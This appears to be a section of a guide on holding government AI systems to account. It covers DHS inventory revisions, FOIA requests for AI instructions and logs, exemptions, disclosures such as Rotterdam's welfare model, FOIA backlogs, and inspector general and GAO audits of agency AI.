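| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, with safeguard answers | Not high-impact, answers erased |
| Consular Consolidated Database, which officers use in visa screening | High-impact | Not high-impact |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | Deployed; safeguards "in progress" | On trial, answers deleted |
| Real-Time Language Translation Services (ICE) | In development | Deployed since June 2025 |
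| Answer Engine, a screening tool (Transportation Security Administration, TSA) | Not labeled high-impact | High-impact |
| AskTSA, which sorts travelers' questions for staff | Deployed | No entry |

DHS explained only one of its two downgrades, describing the consular database as an advanced search function. The other downgrade, which moved the license plate tool back to a trial, matters because a trial of limited size and length is exempt from the minimum safeguards, and the deadline for those safeguards had passed in April. DHS had said the tool became operational in September 2025. Its use may have been reduced since then, but the entry contained no evidence of that.

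The translation tool is the strongest evidence of an omission because both of the conflicting records came from DHS. The January inventory listed this high-impact tool for immigration interviews as in development, when it had already been in operation for more than seven months. A reader in July without a copy of the January inventory would have seen only a well-completed entry.

AskTSA's disappearance from the inventory is harder to interpret. OMB tells agencies to list a discontinued use as retired for one year before dropping it, as DHS did with four others, including the Hurricane Score. However, agencies may delete a use immediately if it no longer meets the criteria for inclusion. That could be why DHS removed AskTSA, but it did not explain the removal.

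Some changes to an inventory are improvements. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticized the erased answers but gave DHS credit for revisiting the list, and he thought the Answer Engine label had made the list more honest.

Comparing versions takes some preparation:

1. Save a dated copy of every version. The Environmental Protection Agency first released its 2025 file on February 10, 2026, and by May its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) page offered a spreadsheet dated May 4 beside a plain-text version dated April 7. Someone who downloaded the "same" inventory in two formats would have had two different editions.
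2. Match entries by name, bureau, supplier and start date. OMB gives each use an identification number but lets agencies remove that column from the public file, so an agency that renames a system can make one use look like a retirement and a new arrival.
3. Sort the differences into changes of label, changes of stage, erased answers, and entries that appeared or vanished.
4. Check the start date of each new or newly deployed entry against the previous version.
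5. Look for waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can excuse a high-impact use from a safeguard, but the agency must publish a summary of the reasons. If the use itself is secret, it must still publish how many safeguards it waived.

The last step has become more important at DHS. In October, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) described a policy that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its bans on particular uses. OMB's publication rule applies to waivers of OMB's own safeguards, so a waiver of one of the department's bans might never be made public.

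### Same entry, different behavior

Suppose a benefits agency lists a system that drafts decisions on claims in its AI inventory. The agency correctly reports that the system went into operation in March 2025, that it is high-impact, and that people can appeal. In June 2026 the supplier replaces the model behind it. The new model misreads the rule on averaging earnings and starts refusing seasonal workers. The agency can leave the entry unchanged in the next inventory, and it will still be accurate.

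OMB's form has no field for the model's name or version. Some agencies mention it anyway. ICE, for example, disclosed that a résumé-screening tool used OpenAI's GPT-4. Other agencies are building systems that make the model easy to replace. Noyes said that the FBI can "plug and play" with different models. This is sensible when suppliers and prices change so often, but it means that one entry can cover several quite different models in a year. The British form would show a change of model if the department updated its record. But the agency can still change the instructions it gives the model, which may alter decisions just as much.

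The form also has no field for how many cases a system handles. A tool that officers try on 50 claims looks the same as one used on five million, so an agency can go from light to almost total automation within a single entry. The form also leaves out how often the system is wrong and how often appeals overturn its decisions. Outsiders would learn far more about drift from these three numbers than from a longer list of systems.

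For now, the start date is the most useful field for linking a system to what the agency does. An outsider can compare refusal rates, processing times and appeal results for the six months before and after that date, allowing for changes in the law or the economy. If refusals jump in a month when no entry changed, the outsider can ask the agency whether it changed the model, the instructions or the share of claims the system handles.

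## Requesting an automated agency's records

An AI inventory seldom shows that an agency replaced the model behind a system or rewrote its instructions, but the agency may have records of both changes. Outsiders can request those records under freedom of information laws, the main one in the United States being the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Requesters have to describe the right records before anyone deletes them, and then overcome the agency's legal grounds for refusing.

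### From letter to lawsuit

A FOIA request can go through five steps:

1. The requester describes the records well enough for staff to find them, and need not give a reason. FOIA covers records that exist, so an agency does not have to answer questions or write a new analysis.
2. Staff search, using methods reasonably likely to find the records. The agency has 20 working days to decide, a deadline it often misses.
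3. Staff check what they found against nine exemptions. Since 2016 they may withhold a passage only if its release would harm the interest an exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. They must hand over whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts.
4. A requester who disagrees can appeal within the agency, or ask the federal FOIA ombudsman to mediate.
5. The requester can sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually go to court without appealing first.

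Judicial Watch (2026), a conservative watchdog group, made the usual demands in a May complaint against DHS. It asked for proof of an adequate search, release of the records by a fixed date, its legal costs and a Vaughn index, which lists each withheld document with the agency's reason for withholding it. Agencies normally produce this index only after someone sues.

An agency may also reply that it found nothing. ICE gave that answer when the Freedom of the Press Foundation asked for body-camera footage from Operation Midway Blitz, although a judge had ordered agents to wear cameras and turn them on. The best response is evidence that the records should exist, which for an AI system could be an inventory entry or a contract amendment.

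In the United Kingdom, a requester first asks the public body to review its refusal, then complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which can order release. Scotland has its own commissioner. Neither route requires a lawsuit, so challenging a refusal is cheaper than in the United States.

### What counts as a record

US agencies must preserve "federal records", and the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains how the term applies to AI. The test is whether the agency relied on the material in a decision, shared it, put it into its own systems or otherwise used it for official business, so using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. Text on a supplier's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is not necessarily "received" by the agency unless someone downloads or captures it and uses it officially.

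Audit trails, the logs of what users asked and what the system answered, get similar treatment. An agency can keep a trail of everything its staff do with an AI tool, and the trail becomes a record only if, for example, the agency captures it for an investigation. Some products let users turn the trail off.

The ICO takes a broader view. *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) announced the ICO's advice on May 6, and the full text is in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. When staff use AI for work, the law covers both the prompts and the output. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the public body must search the tool. The body should also move official material into its own filing system and decide how long to keep it. It cannot withhold AI-generated text just because the text is inaccurate.

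The table applies both sets of guidance to a benefits agency.

| Material | US National Archives | UK regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal letter that AI drafted and the agency sent | A record, kept as long as any other such letter | Covered |
| Instructions the agency wrote for its system | Probably a record | Covered |
| Prompt and answer that an officer saved in the case file and relied on | Probably a record, though the agency may be able to destroy it once the final letter exists | Covered |
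| The same prompt and answer, left on the supplier's platform | Not necessarily "received", so perhaps not a record | Covered if the tool keeps it |
| Answer to a research question that nobody used | Probably not a record | Covered if the tool keeps it |

Under the US guidance, copies of agency records used to train AI are likely to be federal records themselves, as are models and code that the agency or its contractor wrote. The general rules do not yet let agencies destroy training records, so an agency needs specific approval to do so. An off-the-shelf commercial model is not a record. But each agency decides most of these questions for itself, and it can approve destroying short-lived material as soon as nobody needs it.

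This guidance governs what agencies must keep. To decide what they must release under FOIA, courts ask whether the agency created or obtained the material and controls it. FOIA also covers records that a contractor manages for an agency. A requester can therefore argue that FOIA covers logs on a supplier's platform if the contract gives the agency a right to them. That argument is useless once the supplier has deleted the logs, so it makes sense to request the contract early and ask the agency to preserve everything else in the meantime.

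### What to ask for

The sample wording below assumes the requester has found the system's name in the AI inventory and the contract number on USAspending.gov. "System X" stands for the system's name.

| Record | Sample wording | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | "All versions of the instructions that direct System X in deciding or drafting decisions on claims, in force between January 1 and June 30, 2026." | A different goal, or a misread rule |
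| Model version history | "Records sufficient to show each AI model and version System X used since January 1, 2026, with the date of each change." | Whether a jump in refusals followed a new model |
| Test results | "Final reports on the accuracy of System X, including tests before launch and after each change of model." | Errors the agency knew about |
| Decision logs | "A spreadsheet of System X's decisions in June 2026, showing date, claim type, outcome, reason code, model version and any change by staff. Please omit names and claim numbers." | Patterns across thousands of cases |
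| Override rates | "Records sufficient to show, by month, how many of System X's proposed decisions staff changed." | Whether human review does anything |
| Vendor contracts | "Contract [number], with its statement of work, quality assurance plan and every amendment." | What the agency told the supplier to build, and who owns the logs |
| Prompts with outputs | "For the first 50 refusals in June 2026, the text given to System X, its output and the letter sent, with personal details removed." | How a claim became a refusal |

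The phrase "records sufficient to show" lets the agency hand over one list instead of every email on the subject. It also asks for documents, which are all that FOIA gives a right to. If no document contains the override rate, the agency has no duty to write one, but a requester with the decision log can calculate the rate.

Suppose System X proposes 10,000 refusals and staff reverse 100 of them. This 1% override rate could mean that the system is nearly always right or that staff approve its proposals without reading them. If claimants later win 300 appeals, staff caught only a quarter of the 400 refusals that were eventually overturned. That figure slightly understates how well staff did, because some appeals succeed on new evidence, but it is far more informative than the override rate.

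Requesters have used similar wording for other systems. In *FOIA Request For Individual-Level PERSIST Data*, Blair, Hausman and Mukherjee (2025) asked DHS for spreadsheet data that follows immigration cases from beginning to end, which is a good model for requesting decision logs. For chat histories, foiaday (2026), a newsletter writer filing a request every day for a year, sent Illinois police agencies step-by-step instructions for exporting ChatGPT conversations, making it harder for an agency to reply that it doesn't know how.

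A broad request leaves more room for delay. In August 2025 the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Request under the Freedom of Information Act* (2025) asked the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which had used AI to review public comments on proposed regulations, for contracts, guidance, source code, and every query or instruction staff had given the tools, covering nearly five years. The Center's *HHS FOIA* page lists a response due in mid-October 2025 and a later appeal. Agencies also stall on narrow requests, so breadth may not be the cause, but a request for one system's records over six months gives an agency fewer excuses.

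Parts of the center's letter are worth copying. It asked HHS to preserve the records because a lawsuit was likely. It also asked for documents about how HHS handled the request, including the search terms and the places staff looked.

### Grounds for refusing

Three of FOIA's nine exemptions matter most for AI records. A fourth, which protects personal privacy, is usually manageable if the requester agrees to let the agency remove names.

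Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made the exemption easier to use by holding that it covers information a company keeps private and gave the government under an assurance of privacy. A supplier can use it to hide how its model works, how the model is tested and perhaps what it charges. The exemption is a weaker reason to withhold instructions that agency staff wrote, or results from the agency's own cases, because neither came from the supplier.

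Exemption 7(E) protects law enforcement techniques whose release could help people evade the law. Agencies are likely to cite it to withhold fraud detection records, arguing that claimants who know what triggers a flag will avoid it. That argument is sensible for the exact thresholds but much less convincing for the share of flagged people who turned out to have done nothing wrong, so a requester who expects this exemption should ask for error rates separately.

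Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, such as drafts and advice given before a decision. An agency may claim that it also covers an AI system's prompts and instructions, as working material. But an instruction that the system already applies to claimants is a policy in force, much as a spending plan that binds an agency is more than advice. FOIA also requires agencies to publish staff manuals and instructions that affect the public, even when nobody requests them. Instructions that software follows to decide claims serve the same purpose as a manual, so a requester can argue that the agency must publish them too. The agency might answer that they are part of a computer program.

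Courts do reject weak justifications for withholding records. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that ICE and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) had wrongly used Exemptions 5 and 7(E) for some records, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute v. DHS* (2019). In a case about a Mexican journalist detained by ICE, a court told the agency to explain its withholding much more fully, though the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes that the ruling did not force immediate release of the remaining records.

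Sometimes a requester can get a whole class of decisions published. In March 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ordered USCIS to publish its appeals office's past non-precedent decisions, and any new ones, by November 30. The American Immigration Council, one of the groups that requested them, argued that keeping them private could create a "secret" body of law. Appeal decisions are especially useful for finding drift because they contain reasons, which a log of outcomes may lack.

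### What requests have produced

#### Rotterdam's fraud model

The most revealing disclosure so far came from Rotterdam. Between 2017 and 2021, the city used a machine-learning model to score welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and used the scores to choose whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent a long time pressing European authorities to disclose how such systems worked, and most gave it far less than Rotterdam did. The reporters obtained the model and data on the 12,707 past investigations used to train it, and published their findings with *WIRED* in March 2023.

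Because they had the model, they could run it, changing one characteristic of a hypothetical person at a time to see how the score changed. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all raised the score. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions of people. A register entry describing a "risk model for welfare checks" would have been accurate but would have shown none of this.

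Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after criticism from the city's audit office, so the reporters explained a problem others had noticed first. Their method also depended on a model small enough to hand over. If an agency rents a large commercial model, the closest reporters could come would be to get the system instructions and run them on the same model version while the supplier still offers it.

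#### Officials' chat logs

*New Scientist* used the UK's freedom of information law to get the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. He had asked ChatGPT to help with a speech, explain policy and suggest podcasts to appear on, according to johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*. His department refused an initial request that covered both personal and official conversations, then released the official ones when the magazine narrowed it.

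In Washington state, the reporter Nate Sanford obtained chatbot logs from city governments, including Bellingham's. Much of the material was routine drafting, but in one exchange an employee had asked the chatbot to write bidding requirements that would shut out a particular software supplier. The published requirements would have looked like ordinary technical conditions, while the prompt showed their purpose, which is the kind of evidence that budget and contract records leave out.

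These logs came from people typing into a chat window. An automated agency may run on instructions that software passes to other software, and a request for "chat histories" could miss all of them. The request should also cover automated inputs and outputs.

#### Immigration systems

The most sustained US effort concerns immigration. *Reining in AI Surveillance*, by the legal group Just Futures Law, recounts that the group sued with Pangea Legal Services and Mijente on October 4, 2024, for records on AI from DHS and all its agencies. According to the law and security publication Lawfare, the suit produced internal lists that showed more AI tools at ICE than the public inventory did.

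An earlier suit, from 2021, concerned the personal data that ICE buys. Just Futures Law's *JFL v ICE (Data Broker FOIA)* lists the records obtained, including work statements and a quality assurance plan. Another request produced hundreds of pages of emails between ICE and Palantir, along with training manuals, according to a *Guardian* article that Currier quotes. Training manuals are among the more useful records because they contain instructions to staff on what to do with a system's output.

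Other cases are at an earlier stage. Refugees International sued over Asylum Text Analytics, the USCIS tool that scans asylum applications for copied language, after finding that the only public account of its use was a privacy assessment. 404 Media reported that Just Futures Law is suing for unredacted messages between ICE and Palantir about several systems. Democracy Forward, another legal group, sued the Department of Housing and Urban Development and the State Department after they produced none of the AI records it had sought in requests going back to March 2025.

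In these cases, litigation has produced lists, contracts, manuals and emails, but not the instructions inside a system or a log of its decisions. The records obtained are good evidence that a system exists and of what the agency bought it for, but weaker evidence of whether it applies the law correctly.

### More requests, fewer staff

People filed a record 1.7 million FOIA requests in fiscal 2025, about a million more than a decade earlier, according to *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*, an essay by the media lawyer Adam Marshall for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Meanwhile, full-time FOIA staff fell by 16% and the backlog grew by 27% at the 25 agencies covered in the Office of Government Information Services' (OGIS) *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. Some agencies did much better than others.

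| Agency | FOIA staff, 2024 to 2025 | Backlog, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 787 to 548 | 141,420 to 168,505 |
| Education | 110 to 51 | 2,485 to 4,570 |
| Office of Personnel Management | 12 to 11 | 212 to 1,652 |
| Treasury | 196 to 120 | 2,791 to 2,781 |
| Social Security Administration | 32 to 33 | 608 to 498 |
| Small Business Administration | 191 to 287 | 413 to 113 |
| All 25 agencies | 5,085 to 4,272 | 255,890 to 324,543 |

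Homeland Security alone has more than half the backlog, so the total is a poor guide to how long a request to Social Security will take. Staff numbers don't fully explain the backlogs either, since Treasury lost nearly two-fifths of its FOIA staff and its backlog barely changed.

The agencies supplied these figures themselves, and some look wrong. The Small Business Administration reported 287 full-time FOIA staff and total processing costs of $12,736, or about $44 per staff member for the year. Excluding that agency, staff across the other 24 fell by 19%. The Environmental Protection Agency's reported processing costs rose from $442,230 to $39.6 million in one year, probably because the earlier figure was wrong. The overall trend of fewer staff and longer queues is still believable, because most of the large agencies show it.

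AI has made requests easier to write. *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) reports that in a poll for the ICO, around 12% of people said they had made an information request because an AI tool suggested it. Warren Seddon, the ICO's director for information requests, told MPs he could not say for certain that AI was behind the large rise in complaints. UK government departments and agencies have also received record numbers of requests, according to *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests* (Markson, 2026).

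Appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner rose from 593 to 1,084 in a year, while requests to public bodies grew by only 13%. The commissioner, David Hamilton, blamed AI-supported appeals for part of the increase and warned that his office could not provide adequate oversight without more money, according to his *Open Update* (2026). Yet 77% of his decisions were wholly or partly in the requester's favor. Although that figure covers all appeals, with and without AI, it makes it hard to dismiss the increase as meritless appeals.

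Someone who uses AI to draft a request should shorten it before sending it. The ICO warns that AI-drafted requests tend to be long and repetitive and may cite rulings that do not exist. A public body must still answer valid requests, but it may refuse some as excessively burdensome or as part of a campaign in which a group uses AI to send many related requests.

### AI that answers the requests

With so many requests and so few staff, agencies are turning to AI to process them. HHS is testing it, according to *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* (Robles, 2026). The department's 2025 AI inventory includes a "FOIA response agent" at one of its bureaus, according to the trade site DistilINFO, and HHS planned to merge six of its nine request centers into a single processing system in 2026. *The US government plans to use AI to help redact documents* (Dent,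 2026) raises the possibility that the plan will lead the government to withhold more.

The case for answering records requests quickly is strong. A record that arrives after the agency has moved on does little to correct drift, and for a journalist on deadline, a slow release is nearly the same as a slow refusal. Software could search far more files than an official can, and it could treat identical passages the same way, which human reviewers often fail to do. Archives also keep growing. *Tackling the Root Causes of Delays for Government Information*, an essay by Michele Kimball for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes agencies that still process requests with spreadsheets while others have advanced search and redaction tools.

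Marshall, who has litigated records requests for journalists for more than a decade, accepts that the system is broken. He wants agencies to sort the work by how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. Acknowledging a request, telling people where they are in the queue and removing duplicate files are low-risk tasks, because AI does them well and errors are easy to fix. Decisions at the core of the law are high-risk. He also wants agencies to measure whether a tool gets more non-exempt information to the public, and faster.

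Few rules stop agencies from skipping this. A subcommittee on which Marshall served asked the Justice Department in 2024 for guidance on using AI for FOIA, but the department had issued none by the end of September 2026. The White House budget office does not presume that AI used on FOIA requests is high-impact, which Marshall calls a mistake. Each agency therefore decides whether its own tool needs the extra safeguards.

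A further problem arises when the records concern the AI. Suppose a benefits agency uses one platform both to decide claims and to answer records requests, and someone asks for the instructions the platform follows when it refuses claims. The platform searches for them, judges which files match and proposes what to black out. It could get this wrong even if it had no aim of protecting itself. If staff used to withhold technical documents on security grounds, a tool that learned from their choices would probably withhold the instructions every time.

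Human officials have always had a conflict of interest when they release records about their own office, but some object to improper withholding. In spring 2025, immigration lawyers began to notice that USCIS was withholding in full certain forms it used to release in part. A whistleblower then attributed the change to new, unannounced policies, according to the American Immigration Council's *Council Challenges USCIS’s Refusal to Release I-213s and Other Immigration Records*. If a new setting in a redaction tool had caused the change, the lawyers could still have noticed it, but perhaps nobody could have explained it.

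Outsiders can check an agency's AI search by asking for the prompts that staff used to direct it and the results of any sampling. The National Archives suggests that an agency may require its FOIA staff to save these prompts in case they have to defend the search in court. Suppose the tool finds 1,500 relevant documents and rejects 50,000 others. If a person then reads 500 of the rejected documents, chosen at random, and finds five that are relevant, the tool has probably missed about 500 in all, so it found roughly 75% of the relevant documents. Because this estimate rests on only five documents, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 90%. A larger sample would narrow that range.

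Requesters can also ask for a document they already have, such as a manual released in an earlier lawsuit, and compare the two versions. If the new copy has more redactions, they can ask the agency which exemption it now relies on and what has changed. This comparison can reveal that a redaction tool has become stricter, but it cannot uncover records that nobody outside the agency knows about. To find those, the requester needs someone with a right to search the agency's systems directly.

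## Using audit office and inspector general reports on AI

GAO and inspectors general have the right to ask for an AI system's logs, instructions and test results without filing a records request, and they can interview the staff who run it. Their reports are therefore the outside records most likely to show what happens inside an automated agency. How much a report reveals depends on what the auditors tested and what the agency let them see.

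### Powers and process

GAO works for Congress, and the president cannot fire its head, who serves a single 15-year term. Inspectors general work inside the agencies they audit and are easier to remove. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025) counts more than 70 of them, including 36 whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent.

By law, agency officials cannot stop an inspector general from opening or carrying out an investigation or issuing a subpoena, with a few exceptions for matters such as national security. Inspectors general can subpoena private companies, so they may be able to get logs that an AI supplier holds and a FOIA request would not reach. They also have a right to their own agency's records, but no quick way to enforce it.

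GAO takes most of its topics from congressional requests and from laws that order a study. Inspectors general choose most of their own topics, sometimes after a hotline tip, though Congress can also assign them. An audit examines a program, while an investigation examines a person, such as an official suspected of falsifying data.

The Veterans Affairs (VA) inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), which covers tools used in hospitals and clinics, shows how an audit proceeds.

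1. Inspectors opened the review on October 14, 2025. A government shutdown stopped their work from October 20 to November 12.
2. On January 15, 2026 they published an early warning to the department, VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
3. They finished analyzing documents and interviews on February 5.
4. The under secretary for health replied to a draft on May 19.
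5. The final report, with three recommendations and the reply, came out on June 11.
6. VA aims to finish acting on the recommendations by April 2027.

Auditors cannot force an agency to follow their recommendations, but the agency must respond formally to each finding. The inspector general's twice-yearly report to Congress lists the recommendations the agency has not carried out.

### Firings, staff and money

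On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Under a law Congress tightened in 2022, the president must give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law&Crime. Trump gave neither, and eight of the fired officials sued.

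Judge Ana Reyes found in September 2025 that the firings had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate anyone. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) explains that she did not consider losing 30 days of work an irreparable harm. Trump could also have given Congress notice and fired the same people a month later, so in practice the 2022 rule gives Congress a month's warning at most. Reyes put off the remaining questions until the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, and the lawsuit was still open in July 2026.

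Some of the replacements have close ties to the officials they audit. The news site NOTUS reported on several of them in August 2026 in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. Cheryl Mason, now VA's inspector general, used to be a senior adviser to the VA secretary. Draft copies of one report show that she cut sections on the loss of primary care doctors, which she considered outside its scope. She also confirmed that she had ended the office's public preliminary alerts because they were burdensome and had little impact. Mason says her office is still independent and that she alone makes its final decisions.

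Her office has continued to challenge VA's leaders, whom it criticized in the June report. But the January warning appears to be the kind of alert she has since ended. That warning came out nearly five months before the full report and led VA to bring patient safety staff into its AI governance.

Inspectors general are also publishing less. Offices in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than their average for 2020 to 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026). The Education Department's office issued 66% fewer. A 43-day shutdown took up nearly a quarter of that half-year, so it probably explains some of the decline. The staff losses will last longer. By the end of May 2026, the average Cabinet department's inspector general office had 19% fewer people than in December 2024.

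Congress rejected many of the deep agency cuts that Trump requested for fiscal 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). But the Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* points out that an administration can still shrink an inspector general's office by laying off staff, offering buyouts and leaving jobs unfilled.

In September 2025 OMB declined to apportion fiscal 2026 funds for the council that sets standards for inspectors general, telling MeriTalk that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan". The council's website went offline. OMB later released about $4.3 million to keep the council running until January 30, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). OpenOMB's *Inspectors General Council Fund*, a later apportionment file, shows another $3.1 million for the second quarter and $22.1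 million held over to fiscal 2027.

A House bill would abolish the inspectors general's council. The bill's supporters cite a GAO finding that the council often missed requirements when it investigated complaints against inspectors general, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. An amendment from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have inspectors general post their reports on Oversight.gov, their shared site, "in a manner prescribed by" OMB's director. The reports would stay public, but OMB, which inspectors general have criticized, would control how they appear.

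### What an AI audit tests

AI audits differ in how directly they examine an agency's decisions. The table shows how three types of test would apply to a benefits agency.

| Test | Question | Evidence | What a good result establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Do the required documents exist? | Approvals, policies, impact assessments | An official signed off on the claims system |
| Controls | Do the safeguards work? | Access settings, logs, trial cases | Staff can stop a wrong refusal, and do |
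| Decisions | Are the answers right? | A random sample of claims, decided again | How many claimants got the wrong answer |

An agency can pass a paperwork test and fail the other two. For example, its AI system can have a signed impact assessment and still misapply the rule on seasonal earnings.

#### Agriculture, the FBI and the IRS

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA*, a May 2026 report by the Agriculture Department's inspector general, checked the paperwork for the department's 82 operational AI uses. It found that 73 had no authorization to operate, a senior official's formal decision to accept a system's risks and let it run. Two of the other nine lacked required documents, so only seven (9%) had complete paperwork.

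The inspectors also picked eight uses that looked high-impact and asked how the department had classified them. Its technology office had not done or documented the reviews. The inspectors blamed a rollout that prioritized adopting AI over cybersecurity and governance. The department agreed with all four recommendations.

A missing authorization means that nobody had formally accepted responsibility for the system's risk. It does not prove that the system is insecure or that it makes wrong decisions. The figure of 82 may also be too low. Inspectors could not verify that the list was complete because the department relied on the owners of each system to report it.

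After Congress ordered audits of AI in the intelligence agencies, the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) checked the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) intelligence office against 15 legal provisions. Ten depended on action the Director of National Intelligence had not taken. Of the other five, the FBI had met three and the DEA office four. FBI officials also told the auditors that suppliers may build AI into products in ways that buyers cannot verify, which would make any list of AI systems incomplete.

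The tax inspector general looked for evidence that IRS staff had checked the quality of the data behind AI systems. Program managers and data scientists said they had, but only one of five cases had documents describing the testing, according to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*. Managers admitted that they had not made documentation a priority. The checks may well have happened, but the auditors had only the managers' word for it. The IRS said it had already adopted the recommended data procedures and would finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for the safeguards.

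#### Veterans Affairs and the Treasury

VA staff can use two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, with patient information. Inspectors examined an app where staff share prompts and judged 79 of its 135 prompts to be clinical. Of those, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summarizing and six for other purposes.

VA had not labeled either tool high-impact, and its AI leaders compared them to search engines. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text. VA already treats a separate tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes as high-impact, with testing and monitoring.

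The inspectors then tested whether VA would notice if the chat tools caused harm. They searched for mentions of AI in the system where staff report medical errors, which gets about 180,000 submissions a year, and found none. This doesn't show that AI caused no errors, because the form had no category for AI and VA had no way to identify notes that AI had helped write. VA plans to add the category.

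The review did not check whether the notes were accurate. Its error rates come from a published study of AI clinical notes, in which 1.5% of sentences contained fabrications, and 44% of those fabrications were serious. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were serious. At those rates, 1,000 sentences would contain about seven serious fabrications. VA's tools could make more or fewer errors.

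GAO ran a fuller controls test at the Treasury office that makes most federal payments, looking at access by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. In an April 2026 report, GAO compared the office's actions with 14 security controls that applied. MeriTalk reported that the office had given a DOGE employee a laptop without making sure the employee had agreed to the security rules. The office had also accidentally given that employee temporary power to change and delete data in one payment system. GAO found no sign that anyone had changed anything, but the employee had sent unencrypted payment information to another DOGE team.

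These findings concern people, but an auditor could ask the same questions about an AI agent, such as which systems it can change, who approved its access and what it sent elsewhere.

#### Re-deciding cases

None of the audits above tested whether AI had reached the right decisions. Such a test would directly measure whether an agency is applying a rule differently from what the law says. Suppose the benefits agency's system refused 60,000 claims last year. Auditors draw 400 at random and ask experienced caseworkers to decide each one again without seeing the system's answer. If the caseworkers would have approved 32, the error rate is about 8%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 5% and 11%, so roughly 3,200 to 6,400 claims were wrongly refused.

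The auditors could also rerun the system on altered files. They might take the file of an approved claimant with steady wages and move the same yearly earnings into six months. The law averages earnings over a year, so the decision should not change. If the system now refuses the claim, the auditors have found the misread rule.

Re-running a system requires the agency to have kept the model version and instructions it used at the time, while re-deciding claims takes only the case files and trained staff. State investigators already re-decide US unemployment insurance claims routinely, re-examining random samples of paid and denied claims for the Labor Department's Benefit Accuracy Measurement program. The results are self-reported, though, because the states are checking their own work.

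### When agencies refuse

From March 2025 to September 2026, GAO tried to find out what six DOGE teams could do inside the computer systems of the agencies where they worked. It learned that the teams had access to more than 23 systems at four agencies, but could not determine how much access they had. The table draws on Bracken (2026), *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*.

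| Agency | What GAO learned | What GAO did not get | Agency's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Levels of access to eight systems; some training records | Answers to some questions; full documentation | Pending lawsuits or the nature of the information; an "undue burden" |
| Education Department | Two of the six team members had access | The level of access; whether they could delete or alter web content | Pending lawsuits or the nature of the information |
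| Securities and Exchange Commission | Two members took privacy and security training | Whether a contracts system required more training | Pending lawsuits or the nature of the information |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | The team had access to some systems | Whether it followed security rules | GAO lacked authority for the audit |
| Small Business Administration | Nothing from the agency | Everything it asked for | No response |
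| Veterans Affairs | Nothing from the agency | Everything it asked for | No response |

The oceanic agency's lawyer argued that GAO could not audit it at the request of a ranking member, the most senior member of the minority party on a committee. Under that rule, GAO would serve only the majority, which is often the president's party and so has less reason to request audits. GAO replied that it had "ample statutory authority" and that none of the agencies' reasons reduced its right to the information. On confidentiality, it said it routinely obtained and protected the same kind of material in other cybersecurity audits.

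A right to records has little effect if nobody enforces it. The law lets GAO sue, but a judge dismissed its 2002 lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a new suit could take years. Congress can issue subpoenas, but only if a majority is willing.

GAO has had the same problem outside this audit. In May 2026 its leaders told staff about "significant access issues", and its general counsel, Edda Emmanuelli Perez, described "some outright denials", according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026). For a separate study of the consumer bureau, GAO analysts had to rely on public court filings and press releases. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* reports that in another DOGE review, the White House said staff had received ethics training but would not provide proof.

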